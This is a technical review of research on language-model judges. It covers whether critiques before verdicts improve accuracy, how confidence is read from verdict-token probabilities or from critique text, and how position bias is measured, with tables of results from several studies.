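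Ankner and colleagues also averaged the reward over up to 16 critiques of each answer. This helped only on reasoning problems, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. It made no difference when they used the reward to pick the best of several chatbot answers. As the smaller model wrote more critiques, its accuracy kept improving only on reasoning problems with answers one or two sentences long. On problems with longer answers, accuracy began to fall after eight critiques. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between critiques, so one plausible explanation for the small gains is that the critiques mostly shared the same mistakes. Because the method averages rewards, which act as log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to the 0.72 in the calculation above, not the 0.60.

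### When the verdict token repeats the critique

A critique often makes the conclusion clear before the verdict. Once a judge has written that answer B "adds them up wrongly", it will almost certainly give "A" as its verdict. The probability of "A" then mostly measures how clearly the text implies that verdict, and is a poor measure of how close the decision was before the judge started writing.

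Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, ran into this problem while studying judges that check facts rather than compare two answers. The judge reads a claim with its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. Xu used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, and the evidence its annotators had collected. The dataset marks 150 of these claims as having conflicting evidence. One of them is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models answered "refutes", with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

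Four newer judges also chose a side on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims. To check whether "conflicting" had been a close second, Xu read the token probabilities of one of these judges, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The required output had a reasoning field followed by a verdict field. Across 279 usable responses, the verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the judge wrongly chose a side, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most probable tokens. Xu concludes that the written reasoning had already determined the verdict and that the verdict token only repeated it.

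This interpretation is reasonable, but this judge may produce extreme probabilities whether or not it has written its reasons. When Xu first asked it for a single letter with no reasoning field, the letters it didn't choose were just as improbable, with log probabilities between −24 and −30. The letter also wasn't always the first token in the reply. Xu tested only one model and did not edit the reasoning to see whether the verdict would change, a causal test that would settle the question.

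The verdict tokens Xu measured were all close to certain, but those probabilities were a poor guide to whether another run would give the same verdict. Xu had also run gpt-oss-120b through another provider, with the same prompt and greedy decoding, and the two providers returned different verdicts on 62 of the 279 claims, or 22%. Xu did not establish the cause, though small numerical differences between servers can change an early word and with it the rest of the text. The result fits the divided judge in the example above, which gives its verdict a probability near 1 after each critique but reaches different verdicts after different critiques.

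### Recognising the conflict in a fresh context

Xu then tested whether the judges had failed to notice the conflict or had noticed it and chosen a side anyway. He gave each judge the same claims and evidence in a new conversation, with no sign of its earlier verdict. He asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required the judge to quote a passage for each.

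GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side (29 of 44 and 28 of 45). They weren't simply agreeing with the question, because they reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of the cases where the evidence did point one way and they had chosen correctly. For the other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, the test failed a condition that Xu had set in advance. He required them to recognise the conflict in 70% of the cases where they themselves had answered "conflicting", and they did so in only 56% and 54%. The fresh-context result therefore comes from different judges than the token probabilities do.

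In a further experiment, the judge listed the evidence for and against each claim and then received its own list before giving a verdict. This cut GPT-5.6 Terra's wrong choices of side from 44 to 27, but it added 11 false reports of conflict on claims with one-sided evidence. The list contained evidence against the side the judge chose in 18 of the 27 remaining errors, and in 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5.

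Asking the judges about a conflict may draw their attention to something that played no part in the original verdict, so the fresh-context test shows only that they could recognise the conflict when asked. The labels are also uncertain. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims. One marked three as conflicting, and the other marked two different ones. Xu planned a full review but did not complete it. The prompt also matters, because it explained the "conflicting" label at length and gave three examples of its use. When the prompt only listed the four labels, each of the four judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

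### Giving the critique to a second reader

If the verdict token adds little to the text, a developer can read the preference directly from the text. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE*. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human preferences and written reasons on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They inferred a verdict from each critique with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, and compared it with the judge's own verdict and the human preference.

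The two comparisons can give different results. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can write critiques that fully support their verdicts even when people prefer the other answer. A second reader can therefore catch a verdict letter that contradicts the critique before it, perhaps because the judge mixed up A and B. But if the whole critique reflects a mistake, the second reader will usually repeat it.

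The second reader also needs to be able to report a tie, because a critique that describes both answers as harmless contains no preference on safety. The human annotators saw no difference in safety for 95% of the pairs and no difference in overall quality for 14%.

Deleting a critique's last line may not remove the verdict, since the opening sentence may also name a winner. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a model to split critiques into separate claims that can be matched to human reasons. The prompt tells the model to leave out standalone verdicts and not to infer reasons from the final verdict letter, and the model doesn't see which answer people preferred. Its output still records which answer each claim praises or faults.

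Counting the claims for and against each answer would be a poor way to infer the judge's preference. Suppose a critique praises answer B for its clear steps, neat layout and friendly tone, but says its journey time is wrong. Most readers would conclude that B loses, even though three of the four claims favour it. The second reader has to decide how much each point matters, and may weigh the points differently from the judge. It should see only the critique, because if it also sees the original answers it may form its own preference.

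### Measuring confidence from the text

A second reader usually returns a winner but no estimate of how reliable that choice is. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) try to estimate this from the critique. Like Xu, they study judges that check claims against evidence. They compare their method with the usual alternative, which uses the probability of the judge's "yes" or "no" token.

The table gives AUROC for three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on two tasks: checking news summaries against their articles (SummEval) and checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER). Gulati and Wunder used the same measure to check whether right solutions score higher than wrong ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

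| Judge | SummEval, answer token | SummEval, VERDI | FEVER, answer token | FEVER, VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

Qi and colleagues call the token probabilities anti-calibrated. The term fits the SummEval results well, but two of the three AUROC values on FEVER are close to chance. AUROC also measures only the order of the confidence scores, not their calibration.

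It is unclear whether Qi and colleagues measured the probability of a verdict given after a critique. They switched off Qwen's hidden reasoning, let it write its full reply, and then ran the model over that reply again to get the probability of the answer token. They say the judge writes an analysis that leads to a verdict, and their sample analysis ends with the final answer. But their sample prompt asks for "final_answer and analysis" in that order. If Qwen followed that order, the answer came before the analysis and the probabilities are for direct verdicts. Xu's required output, by contrast, put the reasoning first.

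VERDI leaves the token probabilities out and takes three main measurements from the text:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its final verdict.
- The claim-level margin is the share of the checked claims that fall on the majority side. It is 1 if they all point the same way and 0.5 if they split evenly.
- The evidence grounding score is the share of the judge's quotations that really appear in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

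Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines these with the length of the analysis and its counts of hedging words, negations and quotations. It learns the weights from examples with known answers. The method needs no further calls to the judge.

VERDI reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5.4-mini, across the same two tasks and a set of scientific claims. GPT-4.1-mini gave its answer token a probability above 0.999 in more than 99% of cases, so the probabilities had almost no variation by which to rank its verdicts. On Indeed's own data, Qi and colleagues used VERDI to send 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts to a human reviewer, which caught 71% to 88% of the errors on three factual checks. After fitting, the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, differing from accuracy by an average of 2 to 12 percentage points.

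The comparison with Qwen's token probabilities favors VERDI less than it seems to, because VERDI uses labelled examples and the token probabilities don't. With labels, a developer could notice that high probabilities go with errors and reverse the order. For Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, this would turn 0.325 into 0.675, slightly better than VERDI's 0.637. Even without any reversal, token probabilities scored 0.912 against VERDI's 0.806 on one of Indeed's simpler checks, whether a text contains any factual claims about the candidate.

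VERDI is weakest when the analysis is consistent and wrong. In 59% of errors on FEVER, at least four fifths of the intermediate conclusions agreed with the wrong verdict. VERDI can also lower the confidence of a correct verdict. In an invented example from Qi and colleagues, the judge confirms two claims about a job candidate, finds no support for a third, and answers "no" because a single fabricated claim is enough to fail. The verdict follows from the rule, but VERDI assigns it only moderate confidence because the evidence is mixed.

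Qi and colleagues say that the method does not apply to pairwise comparison. Part of the difficulty is probably that a fair critique of two answers mentions strengths of both. If a judge acknowledges that answer B has a clear layout but still prefers A, one of its conclusions favors B, but that is no reason to trust the verdict less.

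## Whether writing a critique first makes the verdict more accurate

Writing a critique first usually makes the verdict more accurate when the judge has to work something out, such as a sum or what a piece of code does. When the question is which answer people prefer, a critique helps less and can make the verdict less accurate. The effect also depends on the judge's size and training, and on how the developer reads the verdict, because reading only the printed score gives less information about a judgment made without a critique.

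### What a critique can add and what it can discard

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A judge that gives a direct verdict has to finish its comparison by the time it has read the prompt. If it writes a critique first, each new token adds computation that can build on the text so far. The judge can solve the problem itself and compare results, or check the answers against each of the user's instructions in turn.

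In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Carol spends 7.5 hours on a song, including 90 minutes of editing, and the task is to find the percentage of time she spent editing. The proposed solution divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. A scalar reward model gave this solution a score of 0.84 out of 1. A judge trained to write critiques converted the 90 minutes into 1.5 hours, found the right answer, 20%, and gave the solution an average score of 0.25.

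The argument against critiques is that each one commits the judge to a single line of reasoning. Suppose a judge scores two travel blog posts, one slightly livelier than the other. If asked only for a score, it might put most of its probability on 7 for both posts but give the livelier one a higher chance of an 8, so that post gets the higher mean score. If the judge first writes that each post is clear and informative, it may give both a 7 with near certainty, and the scores no longer show a preference. Averaging over many critiques could recover it.

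A critique can also widen the scope of the evaluation and bring in irrelevant points. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes judgments that went wrong because the reasoning did this.

### One short critique narrows the distribution

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a specialised judge model. They prompted each judge both for a short explanation followed by a verdict and for a verdict alone. The judges used three formats: scoring each answer separately from 1 to 9, scoring both answers in one reply, and naming the winner of the pair. In the last two formats they saw every pair in both orders.

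The answers came from RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories, and from MT-Bench, where Wang and colleagues kept the 1,132 comparisons on which all human raters picked the same winner.

The mean of the judgment distribution beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, where each case is one judge using one format on MT-Bench or on one RewardBench category, with or without a critique. In ranking, part of the mean's advantage comes from how it combines the two presentation orders, which the next section discusses. The table gives the mean's accuracy in percent.

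| Judge | Format | RewardBench, after critique | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, after critique | MT-Bench, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Separate scores | 87.4 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4o | Scores in one reply | 87.1 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | Ranking | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate scores | 72.7 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scores in one reply | 72.1 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
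| Llama-3.1-8B | Ranking | 74.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Separate scores | 63.8 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Scores in one reply | 68.1 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Ranking | 63.9 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Separate scores | 64.6 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Scores in one reply | 70.5 | 70.8 | 78.3 | 80.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Ranking | 69.7 | 48.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 |

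With the mean, direct judgments were more accurate than judgments made after a critique in 30 of the 40 cases that used scores. In ranking, judgments made after a critique were more accurate in 13 of 20 cases, and four of the seven exceptions involved GPT-4o.

How much a critique appears to reduce accuracy depends on the readout. With separate scores on RewardBench, leaving out the critique raised the accuracy of the mean by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the four judges, but raised the accuracy of the mode by only 1.4 points. Most of the gain therefore depended on using the score probabilities rather than only the most likely score.

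Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a narrowing of the judgment distribution. They report the distribution's average standard deviation for two of the judges, rescaled so that the lowest possible judgment is 0 and the highest is 1. A standard deviation of 0.1 therefore equals 0.8 of a point on the scale from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Format | RewardBench, after critique | RewardBench, direct | MT-Bench, after critique | MT-Bench, direct |
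|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Separate scores | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o | Scores in one reply | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o | Ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate scores | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scores in one reply | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

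When GPT-4o scored answers directly and gave two of them the same most probable score, the mean of its scores still had an accuracy of 72%. When it wrote critiques first, the mean's accuracy on tied pairs was only 64%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 69% and 60%. The tied pairs differ between the two conditions, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits the idea that writing a critique discards weak preferences that are often right.

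Narrowing doesn't always lower accuracy, though. Llama-3.1-8B's distribution also narrowed in ranking, where critiques made it more accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that choosing between two answers at once is harder for a small judge, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses from the narrower distribution. When a judge scores both answers in one reply, the first score may serve as an intermediate step and make a critique less necessary.

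Prometheus-2-7B's direct rankings are hard to interpret because their accuracy on MT-Bench was 33.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The judge gave its verdict as a ">" or "<" sign and may have mixed up the two when it had to answer immediately.

More surprisingly, the short critiques did not improve scoring in RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy there was 81.9% with separate direct scores and 70.2% when it wrote critiques first. A few sentences may be too short to check a long derivation, but writing them may still commit the judge to a score.

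Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank several answers at once. When they asked it to compare the answers in pairs before writing the ranking, its accuracy fell from 69.4% to 61.7% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answers with subtle errors, and from 85.9% to 83.5% on MT-Bench.

All four judges are now old, and they wrote one brief critique per judgment with greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues tried only one critique prompt for each format. The results are a reason for caution about asking an ordinary chatbot for "a short explanation" first, but they are weak evidence about newer models trained to reason at length.

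### Problems with a right answer

Zhang and colleagues produced some of the best early evidence that writing a critique first makes the verdict more accurate. They trained their yes-or-no judges, Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on GSM8K and two word puzzles (joining the last letters of several words and sorting words).

When the judge wrote critiques, using its scores to pick the best of several solutions raised the share of solved problems from 5% to 45.3% on the word puzzles, from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 28% to 44.6% on the harder MATH set. These gains include the benefit of having several solutions to choose from. On university-level abstract algebra, for example, a single solution was right 37.9% of the time. Using a scalar reward model to choose among several raised this to 50.0%, and using the judge with critiques raised it to 53.5%.

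The direct judge did about as well as a scalar reward model or slightly better, and the judge with critiques did substantially better than the direct one. The word puzzles were an especially favourable test because a program generated correct critiques for training. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a correct solution when it wrote the training critiques, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that reached the right verdict. They usually averaged 32 critiques per solution, which took far more computation than a direct verdict. But on GSM8K, averaging just two sampled critiques beat one critique from greedy decoding.

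Many newer models have an optional reasoning mode, which makes it easier to compare the same model with and without reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for three sizes of Qwen3 on RewardBench. Both modes received the same prompt, and the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. The table shows accuracy in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

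| RewardBench category | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

With thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 19 points on both reasoning and the difficult chat pairs, but only 3.5 on safety. A written rubric helped more on safety, raising the model's accuracy to 95.3% without any thinking. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on a specific policy, which the rubric spells out. But the smallest model did slightly worse with the rubric than without it, so a judge also has to be capable enough to apply one.

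This result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who used the same benchmark. One difference is that Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length. Another is that Jayarao and colleagues read only the sampled verdict, so they missed any weak preference in the non-thinking judge's probabilities. Also, a model can still write a short visible explanation before its verdict when its thinking mode is off.

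The benefit also appears in newer and larger models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B as judges, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, they returned only a verdict and a stated probability. The tests used JudgeBench, which measures whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones; LLMBar, which covers instruction following; RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers; and PPE, where it picks the best of sixteen.

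| Test | GPT-5.6 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (350 pairs) | 84.4 → 93.1 | 65.6 → 84.0 |
| LLMBar (419 pairs) | 87.8 → 89.6 | 67.3 → 84.7 |
| RewardBench 2 (300 questions) | 82.7 → 87.8 | 72.3 → 85.0 |
| PPE (180 questions with one right answer) | 74.4 → 91.2 | – |

Each figure comes from a single run on a fairly small sample, and GPT-5.6's gain on LLMBar could be due to chance. The smaller model's reasoning was also limited to about 4,000 tokens, and in 26% to 63% of its judgments the program had to intervene to get a verdict within that limit. The model reasoned about each pair in only one order, whereas its direct verdicts are averages over both orders.

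GPT-5.6's stated probabilities were also closer to its actual accuracy with reasoning (an average error of 0.038) than without it (0.075). This comparison is rough because the reasoning version was run on fewer of the tests. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee good calibration, since Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned too and had the largest error of any generative judge, at 0.087.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* finds a similar split between tasks. Its judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, tested on JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. The gains were limited in safety and knowledge, where some judges became less accurate. The results on knowledge may be weak because writing more can't supply facts the judge lacks.

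### Giving the judge the answer

Subramanian's experiments also suggest why reasoning helps so much on problems with a right answer. He tested 14 decision models, which assign a probability to each option and write no text. On ordinary comparisons, the best matched GPT-5.6 run without reasoning. He then had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer per question and asked the decision models whether each candidate agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 then scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

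Much of the benefit of reasoning on JudgeBench therefore seems to come from solving the problem, which another model can do in advance. Giving the judge that model's answer as a reference works less well when there is no single right answer. On RewardBench 2, which covers several kinds of task, the reference lowered the strongest decision model's accuracy from 87.0% to 81.8%.

If the judge already has the right answer, writing a critique first may make its verdict less accurate. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a question, a reference and a model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. They compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with outputs of up to 8,192 tokens in which the judge reasoned first. They tested thirteen judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, both ways.

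On mathematics, the quick verdict was more accurate for eight of the 13 judges. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 97.7% with quick verdicts and 91.6% with reasoning. The judge can see the reference answer, so it mostly has to match two numbers, and a long check gives it more chances to reject a correct match. The prompts may also have contributed, because only the quick-verdict prompt included an instruction to focus on the final answer.

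On general reasoning, the longer version did better for eight of the 13. Qwen3-4B gained most on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, where its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the structure of the task, not the judge's capability. Their own figures make this doubtful, because reasoning slightly hurt another judge on the same task. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, already scored 93.9% with quick verdicts and fell to 92.7% with reasoning.

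Their overall averages also seem to give larger datasets more weight. By those averages, reasoning improved Qwen3-4B by only 0.25 points, from 87.56% to 87.81%. With all eight datasets weighted equally, the gain is 4.5 points, from 85.2% to 89.7%.

### Stories, summaries and other matters of taste

Creative writing is a natural test of the argument that a critique can discard a useful preference, because readers often can't say exactly why they like one story more than another. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories written for the same prompt on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and counts the one with more upvotes as better. It has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. To reduce obvious biases, it includes only pairs in which the winner had been online for less time, and it balances the lengths of winners and losers.

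One judge learned to answer "A" or "B" directly and agreed with the upvotes 78% of the time. Another was trained to imitate explanations from GPT-4.1 so that it would reason before answering, and it agreed 72% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote an explanation first and had no special training, reached 73%, the best result among the general chatbots.

Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they tested imitation of another model's explanations and took only one critique per pair. Upvotes are also an imperfect measure of quality. LitBench's scalar reward model agreed with the upvotes as well as the direct judge did, but when 46 people compared new AI-written stories, they chose the story it scored higher only 56.4% of the time.

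Human ratings in other tests don't show a clear advantage for reasoning either. Laddha and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to think before every answer. On summaries rated by people, Phi-4's scores had a correlation of 0.520 with the human ratings, compared with 0.479 for Phi-4-Reasoning. On 80 MT-Bench conversations rated by two large language models, the correlations were 0.215 for Phi-4 and 0.570 for Phi-4-Reasoning. Because models supplied those ratings, the second result is weak evidence of whether people would agree with Phi-4-Reasoning. Both models could write up to 8,192 tokens in this test, so Phi-4's scores were not direct verdicts.

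The correlations between Subramanian's generative judges and human ratings of helpfulness were all between 0.43 and 0.44 on 300 answers. Six decision models, which write nothing, had slightly higher correlations, although the margins of error overlap.

### How the judge learned to write critiques

Other work on creative writing suggests that LitBench's result depends on the training method. Raychev and colleagues' Thinking judges, which beat the direct ones on a fixed test set, were trained with rewards for correct verdicts. A judge trained this way can learn which kinds of reasoning lead to the right story, whereas one that imitates GPT-4.1 learns what GPT-4.1's explanations look like and may not be able to use them well. Ankner and colleagues' reward models had a similar problem with a larger model's critiques.

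*Generative Reward Models* (2024) compares training methods more directly. Its judges learned from either UltraFeedback, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, or UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems. One method, STaR-DPO, has the judge write several critiques and trains it to prefer those that reach the right verdict. Another, the Rationalizer, uses critiques written to justify a verdict the judge already has. The figures below are accuracies in percent after three rounds of training on UltraInteract.

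| Method | UltraInteract, one critique | UltraInteract, 32 critiques | RewardBench, one critique | RewardBench, 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-DPO | 85.6 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 79.2 |
| Rationalizer | 90.4 | 90.8 | 58.2 | 58.2 |

The Rationalizer was the better judge on problems like those in its training data, but on RewardBench it did little better than guessing. Its RewardBench accuracy had been 67.0% after the first round, so further training made it worse at unfamiliar comparisons. Anyone who tested the judges only on familiar data would have picked the wrong one for general use.

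A majority vote over 32 critiques raised STaR-DPO's accuracy by almost 5 points on both tests but barely changed the Rationalizer's. This would happen if the Rationalizer's critiques of a given pair almost always reached the same verdict. The gain also depends on the kind of comparison. When STaR-DPO was trained on UltraFeedback's chatbot answers, 32 critiques raised its accuracy on that dataset by only 1.5 points, from 72.1% to 73.6%.

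### Model size and computing cost

Small judges often gain the most from reasoning, partly because they have more room to improve. On JudgeBench, reasoning added 18.4 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 8.7 for GPT-5.6. *Reasoning Is Not Free* also reports that larger judges gain less from choosing when to reason, because their verdicts without reasoning are already better.

A model seems to need a minimum size to benefit from writing a critique first. Jayarao and colleagues' smallest model stayed below 50% accuracy on difficult chat pairs and on safety, even with thinking. In LitBench, the direct judges were about equally accurate at every size, so a model with around 1 billion parameters was enough. The judges that reasoned first were less accurate at the smallest size but improved as size increased, up to 74%. Writing a useful critique of a story may take abilities that a very small model lacks,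 even if it can learn to pick the more popular story.

Reasoning also uses more computation, which could explain part of the gain. Jayarao and colleagues tested this by giving the non-thinking judge other kinds of help. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the averages over the four categories work out as follows:

| Method | Computation relative to one non-thinking judgment | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
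| Three non-thinking runs combined | 3.0 times | 0.9 points |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 8.2 times | 4.5 points |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.4 times | 6.2 points |
| Thinking mode | 1.8 times | 10.5 points |

The figure for the reference answer apparently leaves out the computation needed to write it. Even so, extra computation alone is an unlikely explanation, because repeating the judgment three times used more computation than thinking and barely helped. A judge that misses an error on the first run will probably miss it on the others too.

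These ratios include the work of reading the prompt, which is large and about the same in both modes. Users may notice a bigger difference in waiting time. On a shared laptop processor, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per judgment with reasoning, while a decision model of the same size took 0.7 seconds. Subramanian estimates that choosing among 16 answers costs $0.083 per question when GPT-5.6 reasons about each answer. With one reference answer and a decision model called Jev, the cost was $0.005 and the accuracy was almost the same (90.8% against 91.2%).

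A developer can also use the probability of a direct verdict to decide when to use reasoning. Subramanian had a decision model judge every pair and sent only the uncertain ones to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, sending 17% of the pairs gave an accuracy of 91.7%, the same as using Opus for all of them. On JudgeBench, which was harder, accuracy was 91.5% even with 41% of the pairs sent to Opus, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. *Reasoning Is Not Free* similarly trains a separate program to choose between a direct verdict and reasoning within a fixed budget, while allowing for future questions that may differ from the training data.

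### Whether reasoning makes a verdict harder to sway

Jayarao and colleagues also used 1,000 examples from RewardBench to check how often the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept its verdict after an irrelevant change. For the length test, a model padded the worse answer. The other tests reordered the answers or added a sentence to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

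| Change | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Naming an author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Stating the demographic group behind an answer | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant story about one assistant | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Lengthening the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

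Thinking improved average consistency for every change, but not in every category. When the prompt named an author, consistency on the difficult chat pairs fell slightly, from 85.7% to 83.7%. Some of the overall improvement may not come from resisting bias, because sampling alone makes a nearly undecided judge change some of its verdicts. If thinking makes the verdict probabilities more extreme, as critiques did for Wang and colleagues' judges, fewer verdicts will flip by chance.

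Reasoning can also give an instruction more influence over the verdict. Laddha and colleagues added system prompts that told the judge to be, for example, strict, lenient or concerned with safety. When Phi-4-mini gave quick verdicts, the strict prompt lowered its accuracy from 88.2% to 86.9%. With reasoning, the same prompt lowered it from 87.6% to 75.7%, because the judge began to reject correct answers. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives the prompt more text to influence. Across six such prompts, reasoning widened the range of accuracies for three of the five judges but narrowed it for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The lenient prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10 points when the judge gave quick verdicts, but by only 2.4 when it reasoned first.

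## Position bias in direct verdicts and after critiques

Position bias is a change in the verdict caused by the order in which the judge sees the answers. Developers measure it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a paper on predicting position bias from a judge's internal activations, defines a position flip as a swap that changes which answer wins. A judge that writes "A" both times has flipped, because the letter stood for a different answer each time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge flips.

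A developer needs the first-position preference to see which position benefits, because the flip rate doesn't show this. The first-position preference is the share of verdicts that go to the first answer when each answer comes first equally often. Zheng and colleagues reported both kinds of figure and found that most of their judges favoured the first answer.

Position effects that favor the first answer on some questions and the second on others can cancel out in the total. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most often on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT-4.1-mini result is compatible with chance, yet the paper reports a significant position effect on 24 of the 29 questions for both judges.

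Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, combine the frequency and direction of flips in one score, called preference fairness. It runs from −1, when every pair flips towards the first answer, to 1, when every pair flips towards the second. Their formula simplifies to the number of flips towards the second answer minus the number towards the first, divided by the number of pairs. If 20 of 100 pairs flip, 15 towards the first answer and 5 towards the second, the score is −0.10.

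### Bias that leaves the verdict unchanged

A flip rate counts only the cases where position reversed the verdict. If a judge comparing answers X and Y gives X a probability of 0.95 when X comes first and 0.75 when it comes second, X wins both times and the pair counts as consistent, even though the order changed the probability by 0.20. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) covers such cases by treating a judge as biased whenever the probability of X in one order differs from 1 minus the probability of Y in the other.

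Log-odds make it possible to estimate the size of the effect. Suppose the judge gives X a probability of 0.80 when X comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Assume that position adds a constant s to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, and that q is the judge's preference for X without any position effect. Then

log-odds of X when first = q + s = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

log-odds of X when second = q − s = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

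Half the sum of the two gives the order-free preference, q = 0.49, which converts back to a probability of 0.62 for X. Half the difference gives s = 0.90. The two parsed verdicts, however, contradict each other, because the judge picks X in one order and Y in the other.

The earlier pair, with 0.95 and 0.75, has log-odds of 2.94 and 1.10, so its position effect is 0.92. That is almost the same bias, but q is 2.02, so the judge picks the same answer after the swap. Under this model, a pair flips only if the position effect is larger than the judge's preference between the answers. A test set full of close pairs will therefore produce more flips than one with obvious winners, even if the judge's bias is the same on both.

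In the usual layout, s is the position effect plus any preference for the label "A". If the developer swaps the labels but keeps the order, the same calculation gives the position effect minus the label preference. If the usual layout gives 0.90 and the relabelled one gives 0.50, the position effect is 0.70 and the label preference is 0.20. Separating the two effects takes four judgments per pair instead of two. Shi and colleagues moved the letter together with the position, so part of the position bias they report may be a preference for a letter.

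### When the effect isn't constant

Two judgments always yield a q and an s, so a single pair isn't enough to test the assumption that the position effect is constant. Comparing s across many pairs would test it, as would showing the judge two identical answers. With identical answers, q should be 0, so a position effect of 0.90 predicts a probability of 0.71 for the first answer. If the judge gives 0.55 instead, the effect depends on the pair.

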